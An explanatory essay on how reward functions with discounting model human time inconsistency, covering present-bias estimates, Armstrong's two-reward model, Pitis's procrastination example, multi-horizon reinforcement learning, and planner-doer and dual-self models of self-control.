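# Separating short-term and long-term objectives in a reward function for humans

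## Reward, discounting and changes of mind over time

A reward function assigns a number to each step of a person's or a machine's life, with higher numbers meaning better. Computer scientists write one to tell a learning program what to aim for, and economists use a close relative, the utility function, to describe what people want. People fit this format badly in one respect, because many of them plan to work tomorrow but play again when tomorrow comes, although nothing about work or play has changed. Some researchers respond by splitting a person's reward into short-term and long-term parts, and others by modeling the person as two decision-makers. Both proposals build on the standard theory of how people weigh the present against the future, and on evidence that this weighting changes over time.

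A formal reward function for humans has several uses. An economist who knows how people weigh immediate burdens against later benefits can predict how much they will save or how often they will exercise. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, list household finance, health decisions and labour contracts among the fields that apply such estimates. Economists also use these estimates to judge welfare, since a policy that nudges people to save helps them only if they want, in some sense, to save more. A machine that serves people also needs an account of what they want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, try to infer from past choices which posts a site should show its users and which jobs a person would find rewarding. Their example of how this can fail is someone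 who smokes every day while wishing to quit, since a model that predicts every cigarette may still be wrong about what the smoker values.

Rewards arrive at different times, so a reward function needs a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. Suppose a student is playing today and has to decide whether to play or work tomorrow. A day of play is worth 8 to her that day, while a day of work is worth nothing that day and 10 the day after. Over the three days starting today, her rewards are 8, 8 and 0 if she plays again, and 8, 0 and 10 if she works tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9, today's reward counts in full, tomorrow's is multiplied by 0.9, and the next day's by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The discounted sum is 8 + 7.2 + 0 = 15.2 for playing again and 8 + 0 + 8.1 = 16.1 for working, so she plans to work. In general, the sum is R₀ +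 γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where γ is the discount factor and Rₜ is the reward t steps from now.

### Three discount functions

Exponential discounting multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor γ at every step, so a reward at delay t has weight γᵗ. It is the default in economics and machine learning. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting often fits human and animal choices better. Its weight is 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the steepness, and it falls quickly over the first few steps and then ever more slowly.

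In 1997 the economist David Laibson popularised a compromise between exponential and hyperbolic discounting, the quasi-hyperbolic or "beta-delta" model, which weights rewards in successive periods by 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The ordinary discount factor δ applies for each period of delay, while β is an extra discount applied once to every reward that is not immediate. When β equals 1, the model reduces to exponential discounting. A β below 1 represents present bias, which is extra weight on immediate rewards over all later ones.

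The student's choice about tomorrow differs under the three rules. The table shows how much she values each option, both today and once tomorrow comes.

| Discount function | Play, seen today | Work, seen today | Play, on the day | Work, on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 7.20 | 8.10 | 8 | 9.00 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.3 | 6.15 | 6.25 | 8 | 7.69 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.75, δ = 0.9 | 5.40 | 6.08 | 8 | 6.75 |

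In every row she plans to work. Only in the top row does she do it.

In the textbook example of this reversal, described by Evans and colleagues, a person takes 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, yet prefers 110 dollars after 31 days to 100 after 30. With the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + t), t in days, the 110 dollars tomorrow are worth 110/2 = 55 today, less than the 100 available now. If both payments are moved 30 days later, they are worth 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so the person prefers the larger sum. The two values are equal when the smaller payment is nine days away. Until then she intends to wait for the 110 dollars, and from then on she intends to take the 100. An exponential discounter never reverses her preference this way, because however far off the payments are, her choice depends only on whether γ exceeds 100/110, about 0.91.

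Hyperbolic weights also create a technical problem, because they shrink so slowly that their sum over an endless future is infinite. An agent comparing two infinite totals has no basis for choosing between them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) avoids the problem by focusing on tasks that are certain to end.

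### Why only exponential discounting keeps to a plan

Time inconsistency means ranking the same future options differently merely because time has passed. According to Skalse and Abate, a discount function avoids this if and only if, whenever it ranks one stream of rewards above another, it keeps that ranking when both streams are delayed by any equal number of steps. Exponential functions are the only ones that satisfy this condition, for which Skalse and Abate cite a 1955 proof by the economist Robert Strotz.

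The exchange rate between neighbouring days is the weight on the later day divided by the weight on the earlier one. As time passes, both of the student's options come closer by the same amount, so she switches only if this rate changes on the way. Only exponential discounting keeps the rate constant, at γ for every distance. Under any other rule, the rate differs between some two distances, and a pair of rewards whose ratio lies between the two rates will produce a switch. The student's rewards have a ratio of 8/10, or 0.8. With k = 0.3, the hyperbolic rate is 0.81 between tomorrow and the day after but 0.77 between now and tomorrow, and 0.8 lies between them. The quasi-hyperbolic rates are 0.9 and 0.675, a much wider gap, so many more pairs of rewards would produce a switch.

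A person can be consistent over time and still be impatient. Cheung's (2024) encyclopedia entry shows two exponential discounters side by side, one who always prefers the smaller, sooner reward and one who always prefers the larger, later one. A student with a discount factor of 0.7 is like the first. On the day of the choice, she values work at 7 and play at 8, and she ranked them the same way the day before. She plays, as she had always intended, and no formal model would represent her as having two objectives.

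Inconsistency over time can leave a person worse off by her own judgment at every date. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). Buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit at the step after that is 30. At the start, the agent values the whole sequence at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is more than the 0 it gets from going home, so it buys the membership. Once inside, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home, having paid for nothing. Skalse and Abate conclude that "best" no longer has a single meaning for such an agent, because the policy that looks best before it buys the membership looks wrong once it is in the gym. Anyone who models the agent has to choose which of these evaluations to use.

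### How large present bias is

How often the reversal should occur in real life depends on β. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) pooled estimates from 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. For money, they put β at 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for researchers' tendency to report the expected result. For other rewards, they found 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and no sign of selective reporting. Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, but weaker than for rewards such as consumption.

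The average present bias measured for money is too weak to produce the switch in the textbook example. If one day of ordinary discounting is negligible, a person switches from 110 dollars to 100 only when β is below 0.909, and the average β in these experiments is higher. But the student, with δ at 0.9, gives up her plan whenever β is below 0.889, and the average β for non-monetary rewards is well below that.

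Money is also awkward to measure with, because someone who receives 100 dollars today need not spend it today. Experimenters have therefore turned to tedious tasks, which participants have to perform at a known time. In the convex time budget, a common design for both kinds of reward, participants divide money or tasks between an earlier and a later date at a series of interest rates, and the researcher estimates β from all their choices. Imai and colleagues gathered results from studies using this method. For money, 193 estimates from 20 studies average 0.994 or 0.976, depending on the statistical model, which indicates hardly any present bias. For effort, 24 estimates from nine studies average 0.907 or 0.880. Two methods of correcting for selective reporting give 0.90 to 0.93 for effort, while a third gives 0.993, which is statistically indistinguishable from no present bias.

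The estimated present bias has tended to shrink as more data have come in. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), an earlier version of the 2025 analysis, reported 0.87 for money after correction and 0.66 for other rewards. The newest synthesis, a bachelor's thesis at Charles University in Prague titled *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2026), covers 1,050 estimates from 130 studies. The estimates average 0.919, and correcting for publication bias raises the average to between 0.95 and 0.99. The thesis finds that signs of selective reporting are concentrated in field studies and studies of effort, where the evidence for a sizeable bias had looked stronger. It has not been reviewed by a journal and its average mixes all kinds of reward, so it does not replace the 2025 figures, but it is a reason to treat the effort estimates as provisional.

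Estimates of present bias also vary considerably around the average. In the 2021 dataset, 57% of the money estimates showed present bias, 36% showed none, and 7% showed a bias towards the future. It is also not settled whether a person has a single β that applies across domains such as money, food and effort. Cheung and colleagues cite one study in which present bias for money and for food were correlated (0.60) and another in which present bias for money and for effort were unrelated (−0.05).

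### Other explanations of a reversal

Even a real reversal of preference may come from doubt about whether the later reward will arrive, rather than from a conflict between short-term and long-term objectives. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, treat the discount function as a survival curve, which gives the probability that a reward is still available after a wait. If the risk of losing the reward is constant and known, the curve is exponential. If the risk is constant but unknown, averaging over the possible risks can produce a hyperbolic curve. A reward that has lasted a month probably has a low risk of being lost, so the thirty-first day of waiting seems less risky than the first.

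Suppose the student does not discount at all, but thinks promised rewards are equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 50% chance of vanishing each day. She then gives a reward one day away a weight of 0.75, and a reward two days away a weight of 0.625. Choosing between play now and the reward from work tomorrow, she compares 8 with 7.5 and plays. With both options delayed by a day, she compares 6 with 6.25 and works. This looks just like present bias, but it involves only one objective and sensible caution about whether rewards will arrive.

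When the day comes, though, the offer has lasted a night, so by Bayes' rule the chance that it is safe rises from one half to two thirds, and the weight on a further day's wait rises to 0.83. Work is now worth 8.3 against 8 for play, so she keeps to her plan. Doubt of this kind can explain why people answer two questions differently in one sitting, but not why someone who has learned from the wait abandons her plan for a particular Tuesday when that day arrives.

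Experiments that test the same people more than once give better evidence. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. Certainty therefore contributes to present bias, as theories that explain the bias by doubt predict, but the result also suggests that experiments understate the bias when a choice only might take effect. The result comes from a single unpublished experiment. Imai and colleagues found that studies of choices about money tended to report more present bias when they took steps to remove doubt about payment, though the pattern depended on what else the analysis controlled for.

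Transaction costs are the other main possible explanation for present bias in choices about money. Suppose collecting any delayed payment takes 15 dollars' worth of trouble, while an immediate payment takes none. A person with no time preference will choose 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, because the 110 is worth only 95 to her after the trouble of collecting it. When both payments are a month away, she will choose the 110, because the two are then worth 95 and 85. Experimenters equalize these costs by splitting the participation fee, so that every participant has something to collect on both dates. Present bias for money has tended to weaken under such controls, and *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* likewise associates equal transaction costs with a higher β.

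*How Soon is Now?*, a laboratory study with 494 participants in Kenya, raises the possibility that when researchers made the two payments equally troublesome to receive, they also delayed the "immediate" one by some hours, which could hide the present bias they meant to isolate. The experiment varied whether same-day payments came straight after the session or at the close of business. Across studies, Imai and colleagues find, as expected, more present bias when the money arrives by the end of the session than when it arrives later that day. They regard both doubt about payment and transaction costs as minor factors that many experiments have controlled well.

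A machine designed to help the student should respond differently depending on why she plays. If she doubts that work will pay off, it can offer her information or a firmer guarantee. If starting work is a nuisance that her reward function left out, the designer can add the nuisance to the function, or the machine can remove it. Neither case involves a second set of wishes to weigh against the first. The evidence for conflicting objectives comes from the reversals that remain when the later reward is certain and the trouble is equal, and these are better documented for food, leisure and effort than for money. Even for those reversals, β measures only how far choices shift. Cheung and colleagues caution that their 2021 analysis supports time inconsistency in general and cannot identify one model of it, and a person with two rewards discounted at different rates would shift in much the same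 way.

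## A person with two rewards and two discount rates

A person can abandon her plans even if she discounts exponentially, provided that her reward has two parts and she discounts each part at its own rate. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a very simple model of such a person. On each day t she receives a long-term reward L(t) and a short-term reward S(t), and she values everything from that day on as

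V(t) = [L(t) + γₗL(t+1) + γₗ²L(t+2) + …] + [S(t) + γₛS(t+1) + γₛ²S(t+2) + …]

Here γₗ, the discount factor for long-term reward, is at most 1, and γₛ, the discount factor for short-term reward, is smaller. Both rewards count in full on the day they arrive, but short-term reward loses value faster the further away it is. Armstrong's examples of short-term reward include sex, drugs and food, which motivate a person strongly only when she can have them soon.

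The person restarts this sum every day, which makes her inconsistent. For any plan that starts tomorrow, let A and B be its long-term and short-term parts, as valued tomorrow. Tomorrow she will rank plans by A + B. Today everything in the plan is one day further off, so she ranks the same plans by γₗA + γₛB. If both discount factors equalled γ, she would rank them today by γ(A + B), which gives the same order as A + B. But with γₗ at 0.9 and γₛ at 0.5, B has only five ninths as much weight relative to A today as it will have tomorrow. A plan that gives up some B for more A therefore looks better today than it will when she has to carry it out. Someone who received only one of the two rewards would not have this problem, because she would be an ordinary exponential discounter.

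Armstrong notes that one can read the short-term reward as a greedy subagent inside the person. But the formula needs only one agent, who adds both rewards and acts on the total.

### Work and play with two discount rates

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives a numerical example of a model of the same form, called the Procrastinator's Peril. Its numbers can replace the student's earlier ones. Each day she either works or plays. A day of play earns her a short-term reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work earns her a long-term reward of 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The benefits of work come later, so the 0.3 is best read as their value credited to the day she does the work.

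An endless stream of equal rewards r with discount factor γ adds up to r/(1 − γ). Playing forever is therefore worth 0.5/0.5 = 1, and working forever is worth 0.3/0.1 = 3. Pitis compares these with two plans that begin with play and then switch permanently to work.

| Plan, valued today | Play part | Work part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
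| Play today, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Valued from today, play tomorrow is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, and on the day after that play is worth 0.125 and work 0.243. So the student plays, intending to start work in the morning. In the morning, play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the best plan is again to play that day and work from the next. If she makes a new plan every day, she plays every day and ends up with the plan worth 1.00, the lowest in the table. Putting off work gains her 0.2 each day, but playing every day is worth 2.2 less than the best plan.

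Playing forever is close to the worst life available to her, but a single day of work followed by endless play would be worse, because she would give up a day of play and get almost nothing for it. That life would be worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

The same pattern occurs with other discount factors. If the student's short-term discount factor were 0.8 instead of 0.5, play would be worth more than work for longer, and her best plan would be to play for five days before starting work. The next day she would again want five days of play. As long as play gives more reward than work on the day itself and she discounts play more steeply than work, she keeps postponing work. Pitis uses the example to motivate a theorem about when rewards of this kind can be combined consistently.

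### Why a mixture of discount rates looks hyperbolic

Some payoffs belong to both kinds of reward. A good dinner with a friend is pleasant that evening and also helps maintain the friendship. If a payoff contributes equally to both rewards, its weight at a delay of t days is (0.9ᵗ + 0.5ᵗ)/2, which gives 1, 0.70, 0.53 and 0.43 for delays of 0 to 3 days. The hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kt) with k = 3/7 gives 1, 0.70, 0.54 and 0.44. An experimenter who measured the student's choices over a few days would struggle to tell the two curves apart.

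The resemblance arises because the short-term half of the payoff disappears first. The exchange rate between neighbouring days is 0.70 at the start, then 0.76, then 0.81, and it approaches 0.9 as only the long-term half remains. A rate that rises with distance produces reversals. The two curves diverge over longer delays. After 20 days the mixture has a weight of 0.06 and the hyperbola 0.10, and the relative gap keeps widening because the mixture has by then become an ordinary exponential curve. The mixture's weights also have a finite sum of 6, so the student can compare endless futures without the infinite totals that arise under hyperbolic discounting.

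The match improves as the mixture includes more discount factors, and it becomes exact when the mixture includes every γ between 0 and 1. The average of γᵗ is then the integral of γᵗ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(1 + t). The average is 1/2 at a delay of one day and 1/3 at two days. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) extends this to any steepness k by averaging γᵏᵗ instead, which gives 1/(1 + kt).

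Doubt about whether a reward will arrive, as described earlier, can also produce a hyperbolic curve. The curve's shape alone therefore cannot show whether a person has many discount rates or is uncertain about a single rate of risk.

Two rewards can also produce a reversal that no single discount function allows. Someone with one reward multiplies two payoffs due on the same day by the same weight, so their ranking stays the same as the day approaches. On Monday, the student ranks Tuesday's work above Tuesday's play, but on Tuesday the student reverses the ranking. This test is less decisive in practice because it assumes that the 0.3 belongs to the day of the work. If an observer assigns the benefits of work to a week later, a hyperbolic discounter with one reward could make the same switch.

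### Machines that learn over many horizons

Computer scientists used several discount factors at once well before 2017, mostly without asking whether this described a person. Fedus and colleagues review earlier work, including a 1994 paper by Feinberg and Shwartz on optimal behaviour when two value functions have different discount factors. A 2015 paper by Edwards, Littman and Isbell comes closest to Armstrong's model, because it splits a reward function into components and gives each its own discount factor.

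Psychologists' findings about hyperbolic choice led to a different line of work, with one reward and many discount factors. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) built a learning agent out of many "micro-agents", each discounting exponentially at its own rate. The agent as a whole discounts hyperbolically. This design is appealing because it keeps a shortcut used by standard learning algorithms, which estimate the value of a situation from the value of the next one. The shortcut relies on exponential discounting, so the agent uses it to learn many exponential values and then combines them.

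Fedus and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. Their agent learns a separate value estimate for each of several discount factors and takes a weighted sum. They first tested it in a small artificial world where the agent chooses one of several paths. Longer paths end in larger rewards, but at every step the agent faces an unknown risk of dying that varies between attempts. Theory favours hyperbolic discounting when the agent's assumptions about the risk are right, and in that case the hyperbolic estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor. When the agent assumed the wrong distribution of risk, the advantage shrank, with errors of 0.235 and 0.266 respectively.

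The hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 Atari games. Fedus and colleagues then trained another version that learned over all the same horizons but chose its actions by ordinary exponential discounting, and it did about as well. The improvement therefore came from learning over many horizons, which seems to help the network represent the game better. Choosing actions hyperbolically added no measurable benefit. Each result is based on three training runs per game.

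In later work, *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an agent ten discount factors and trains a small network to weight them according to the situation, so the agent can shift between horizons. On three grid-world tasks in succession, the agent scored between 36 and 40 out of 40, close to the score of the best single discount factor for each task. In five runs, though, the weights settled on poorly suited discount factors in the third task. The tasks are tiny, and the paper leaves a comparison with other adaptive methods to future work.

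The weights in this system mean something different from the student's two discount factors. Samiei and colleagues train the weights to raise the total undiscounted reward, so the agent should stop using a short horizon when it no longer helps. The student's steep discounting of play, however, is part of her preferences. Adjusting it to make her more productive would change those preferences rather than serve them better.

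Brains may also use several time horizons. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that, in rats, dopamine signals in different parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, reflected predictions over different spans of time. The signals became faster and the discounting of future rewards became steeper from the lower part of the striatum to the upper outer part. This gives some biological support to a mixture of discount rates. It is less relevant to Armstrong's split, because the regions appear to value the same rewards over different horizons, whereas his person receives two distinct kinds of reward.

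### Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents

How an inconsistent person behaves depends on what she believes she will do later. In the 1950s and 1960s, the economists Robert Strotz and Robert Pollak described two extremes. A naive person believes her later self will share her present preferences, and a sophisticated person knows exactly how those preferences will change. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) was the first paper to compare the consequences of the two assumptions in detail. Skalse and Abate define both for artificial agents and add the resolute agent, which keeps to the plan that looked best at the start.

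In their example of the gym membership, the three end up with different outcomes, valued here as they look from the start:

- The resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, for a value of 1.
- The naive agent buys it with the same intention, changes its mind in the gym and goes home, for a value of −1.
- The sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home without exercising. It therefore never buys the membership, for a value of 0.

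All three agents have the same rewards and the same discount function. With exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate prove, the three would behave identically.

The sophisticated agent has to solve a kind of game against its own future choices. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) warn that inconsistent discounting can lead to very poor behaviour, but prove that a rational policy exists for an agent that knows its own inconsistency. Under this policy, the agent picks the best action available now, taking as given what it will want later.

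Real people seem to be somewhere between naive and sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that people use commitment devices, which are steps taken now to remove or penalise a later tempting choice, such as alcohol clinics and savings clubs that lock money away until Christmas. A naive person would see no use for these, because she expects to behave well without them. But many people also fail to give up smoking or tempting food while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow, and a sophisticated person would not make that mistaken prediction.

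O'Donoghue and Rabin find that sophistication leaves a person better off when an activity takes effort now and brings benefits later, such as writing a paper, because she knows what a delay will lead to. When the reward comes immediately, sophistication can make her worse off. Suppose the student can take one day's holiday in any of four weeks, and it is worth 10 in the first week, 16 in the second, 25 in the third and 40 in the fourth. She multiplies any later reward by 0.6, however long the delay. If she is naive, she expects to wait for the 40, which is worth 24 to her in advance. She waits through the first two weeks but takes the holiday in the third, because 25 now is more than 24.

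If she is sophisticated, she knows that she will give in during the third week. Waiting in the second week is then worth only 0.6 × 25 = 15, so she would take the 16. In the first week she foresees that too, so she compares 10 now with 0.6 × 16 = 9.6. She takes the holiday at once and gets the least of the four. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this "unwinding". They find that even a very slight present bias can severely harm people in this way, but only if they are sophisticated. For tasks with immediate costs, a slight bias can severely harm only naive people.

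In the work-and-play example, the resolute student plays today and works from tomorrow on, for a value of 3.20. She has to remember that she has already played, because nothing else distinguishes the second day from the first. The naive student replans each day, as above, so she plays forever and gets 1.00.

Without memory, the sophisticated student also plays forever. Her choice tomorrow cannot depend on what she does today, so she expects to act the same way tomorrow whether she works or plays now. Her future behavior therefore doesn't affect today's comparison, and she chooses play at 0.5 over work at 0.3. The same reasoning holds on every later day. The sophisticated agent in the gym example could protect itself because its first choice determined whether it would ever face the second. The student foresees that she will keep playing, but nothing she does today can change that.

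### Personal rules and willpower

Memory gives the student a way to control her impulses. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who has studied impulsive choice since the 1970s, argues that people control themselves largely by treating each choice as evidence of how they will choose in future. In Ainslie (2013), *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, a drinker refuses a glass tonight because giving in would make her less confident that she will refuse tomorrow. He compares this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties cooperate because cheating once would end the cooperation, except that here the parties are the same person on different days. In this account, a person can exercise willpower by keeping track of her own choices, without a separate mental faculty for it.

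The following calculation uses Pitis's numbers, though neither Pitis nor Ainslie makes it. Suppose the student adopts a rule that she works every day as long as she has never played, and that a single day of play ends the rule. Once she has broken it, her choices no longer affect one another, and she plays forever. Until then, she chooses each morning between working today and every day after, worth 3.0, and playing today and every day after, worth 1.0, so she works. Nobody enforces the rule, and she keeps it with the same preferences that made her play forever without it.

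Under the rule, she compares long stretches of play and work instead of single days. Over a long enough stretch, work is worth more because its reward is discounted more slowly. Adding up the discounted rewards for each day shows how long the stretch must be.

| Days settled by today's choice | Play on all of them | Work on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
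| 4 | 0.94 | 1.03 |

She plays if she expects the lapse to lead to only one or two more days of play, and works if she expects it to lead to at least three. When she is unsure, her choice depends on how likely she thinks the lapse is to end the rule. A lapse is worth 3.20 if she returns to work for good the next day and 1.00 if it ends the rule, so she works if she puts the chance of it ending the rule above one in eleven.

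The figure of 3.20 also shows that exempting a single day is always worth 0.2 more to her than keeping the rule, if she can persuade herself that the day will not count. Ainslie regards rationalisations such as "today is special" as the main threat to self-control. An excuse that works today will also work tomorrow, unless it refers to something rare, such as a birthday.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to begin again after a collapse. A student who expects to play forever gets 1.0 from playing today, but only 0.8 from working today and then going back to play. She again has a reason to work only if she thinks the chance that today's work will restart the rule is above one in eleven. Ainslie describes addicts similarly. They still respond to incentives, but they have broken so many resolutions that they can no longer propose one they believe, which he likens to bankruptcy. Alcoholics Anonymous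 and similar groups advise people to resolve to stay sober one day at a time, and he sees this as a way to restart the bargaining when trust is low.

Both endless play and endless work are thus sophisticated behaviour for a student with a memory. Which one occurs depends on what she expects herself to do, which her rewards do not determine. Skalse and Abate show that the same difficulty arises even in tasks that are certain to end, where one situation can have several sophisticated policies with different values. The student's rule, however, works only if she does not know of a last day. If she knew that the choice would end on a certain Friday, a lapse that day would have no later consequences, so she would play. Her choice on Thursday would then not affect what she did on Friday, so she would play on Thursday too, and by the same reasoning on every earlier day.

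Experiments give Ainslie's mechanism some support. A systematic review, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, found four experiments that tested "bundling", in which people choose for a series of occasions at once instead of one at a time. Three of the four made participants more patient. Two of them compared three groups, who chose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one on several dates. The first group chose freely each time. The second also chose freely, but the experimenters told them that people's first choice usually predicts their later ones. In the third, each person's first choice determined all the rest. The second group was more patient than the first, and the third was more patient still.

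The third group's choices follow from arithmetic like that in the table above. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, call this an additive model, because a bundle is worth the sum of the discounted values of its rewards. The second group is the real test of Ainslie's idea, because only the participants' predictions about themselves linked one choice to the next. The effect was smaller in that group, and some participants may have taken the remark as a hint about what the experimenters hoped to see. Ainslie also co-authored one of the two studies, and he himself calls the evidence suggestive.

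His other evidence about lapses comes from a 1977 comparison of experiments in which alcoholic volunteers drank punch without being able to tell whether it contained alcohol. They craved more when they believed they had drunk alcohol, but the alcohol itself did not increase their craving. This fits the view that a lapse does harm by changing what people expect of themselves.

A rule of this kind also requires the student to notice her lapses and count them honestly. *Willpower and Personal Rules*, an economic theory paper, examines how self-serving memory and excuses limit people's ability to monitor themselves. If the student remembers last Tuesday's play as illness, she can believe she kept her rule. A more recent article, *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, applies Ainslie's account to smokers who would pay to be sure of quitting and yet want the next cigarette.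 More information will not help them, because they already know that smoking harms them, but a rule can help by raising what is at stake in a single cigarette.

### What the two-reward model leaves out

Armstrong cautions that the short-term pleasures he lists are really "much more complicated". The most obvious simplification in the work-and-play example is that the student never tires of play, so her thousandth consecutive day of it gives the same reward of 0.5 as her first. Pitis considers a variant in which play is rewarding only if she has not played for some time, and in which she discounts it at the same rate as work. Her preferences shift from the original kind of play to this occasional kind over ten days. If she acts on each day's preferences, she plays for five days and then on every tenth day. She needs no rule to make her work, because constant play no longer attracts her.

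Armstrong's formula also leaves out hunger, thirst and craving, because the value of a short-term pleasure changes only with its distance in time. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) models animals that learn separate values for food and water and weight them by their current needs, so the same meal is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. If a person decides after lunch to have a light dinner but orders a large one that evening, she may have become hungry, with no change in how she discounts. In addiction, today's consumption can also strengthen tomorrow's craving, which a fixed reward for each dose cannot represent.

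Dividing reward into two kinds is an idealisation, since most activities contribute to both. Play can build friendships, for example, and work can be absorbing. The model can allow for this by splitting each activity's payoff between L and S, but then each activity has its own discount curve that depends on the split. This might explain why present bias is weaker for money than for food and other things people consume immediately, if money counts mainly as long-term reward. A quasi-hyperbolic model with a separate β for each kind of payoff would explain it equally well, and neither model specifies in advance how large the shares or the βs should be.

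Finally, the formula subtracts nothing for the effort of self-control. A student who works because she has a rule gets 0.3 for the day whether she sits in an empty library or next to a friend playing her favourite game. Most people would find it harder to work next to the friend, and some would pay to avoid it.

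## Separate decision-makers and the cost of resisting temptation

A second family of models includes a cost of resisting temptation, which the two-reward formula leaves out. These models divide the person into one decision-maker who looks ahead and another who acts for the moment, and the cost arises whenever the first controls the second. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) lists two alternatives to these dual-self models: time-inconsistent preferences, such as present bias, and a single decision-maker for whom temptation is a property of each option. The paper applies these ideas to recommender systems, as does *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022).

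### A planner and a series of doers

Thaler and Shefrin (1981) published the first formal model of this kind in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) described it among Richard Thaler's contributions when he won the economics prize. Thaler and Shefrin wanted to explain why people restrict their own choices, even though in standard theory a consumer can never gain by having fewer options. Their working paper (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) gives the example of Christmas clubs, which were popular even though they paid no interest for many years.

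Their model treats a person as an organisation with one planner and a separate doer for each period of life. The doer of period t chooses that period's consumption, cₜ, and gets satisfaction Zₜ(cₜ), which always rises with consumption. It has no interest in any other period. The planner ranks whole lives by V(Z₁, Z₂, …), which depends on the satisfaction of every doer, but does not control spending directly. Without restraint, the first doer borrows against all future income and spends everything, leaving nothing for the later doers.

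The planner can restrain a doer by imposing a rule, such as a ban on borrowing or an annuity that pays out a fixed sum each period, or by changing what the doer wants, through a parameter θₜ that Shefrin and Thaler compare to guilt. With more guilt, the doer gets less pleasure from each extra unit of consumption and stops sooner, but it also gets less enjoyment from what it does consume. This lost enjoyment is the cost of self-control, and the planner raises θₜ until the loss to today's doer, as the planner weighs it, equals the gain to later doers.

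Rules make guilt unnecessary, because a fixed allowance already keeps the doer from overspending. But someone has to enforce them, and they adapt badly to surprises. Shefrin and Thaler compare the problem to a bank whose owner hires a loan officer. When the owner made the loans herself, she used both a credit score and an interview. The employee may interview just as skilfully, but he does not keep the profits and may be careless, so the owner may tell him to use only the score. People do something similar when they refuse all borrowing. Shefrin and Thaler mention students who turned down subsidised loans at about 3% interest, although they could have put the money in a savings account and made a sure gain.

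In Strotz's account of inconsistency, today's self conflicts with tomorrow's, while in the planner-doer model the planner and the current doer conflict at the same moment. Shefrin and Thaler think Strotz needed something like this to justify precommitment. If a man at three o'clock prefers fish for dinner but at dinner time prefers meat, the change alone gives him no reason to buy fish in the afternoon. He has a reason only if he regards the afternoon preference as the right one. The model assumes this judgment by giving the planner authority over the doers, though whether the planner deserves that authority is a question about welfare.

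### A long-run self that pays for control

*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) extends the idea beyond saving and explicitly models self-control as reducing utility. Each period has two steps. In the first, the long-run self decides how far to alter the short-run self's preferences, and any alteration lowers the utility of both. In the second, the short-run self, which exists only for that period, takes the action it now prefers. The two selves get the same utility within a period and differ only in that the long-run self also counts later periods, discounted exponentially. The long-run self cannot fix all its future choices in advance, so it loses utility each time it exercises control.

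Because the short-run self always responds in a predictable way, the long-run self can in effect choose the action and pay the price attached to it. In the simplest version, the price is

cost = λ × (the most enjoyment available now − the enjoyment of the chosen action)

where λ measures how hard self-control is. The long-run self maximises the discounted sum of enjoyment minus these costs.

In the student's first set of numbers, with a discount factor of 0.9, play is worth 8 to her on the day itself, and work, which gives a reward of 10 a day later, is worth 9 before subtracting any control cost. Working denies her short-run self the whole 8, so the control cost is 8λ. She therefore works only if 9 − 8λ is more than 8, so λ must be below 1/8. At λ = 0.1 work is worth 8.2 and she works, but at λ = 0.2 it is worth only 7.4 and she plays.

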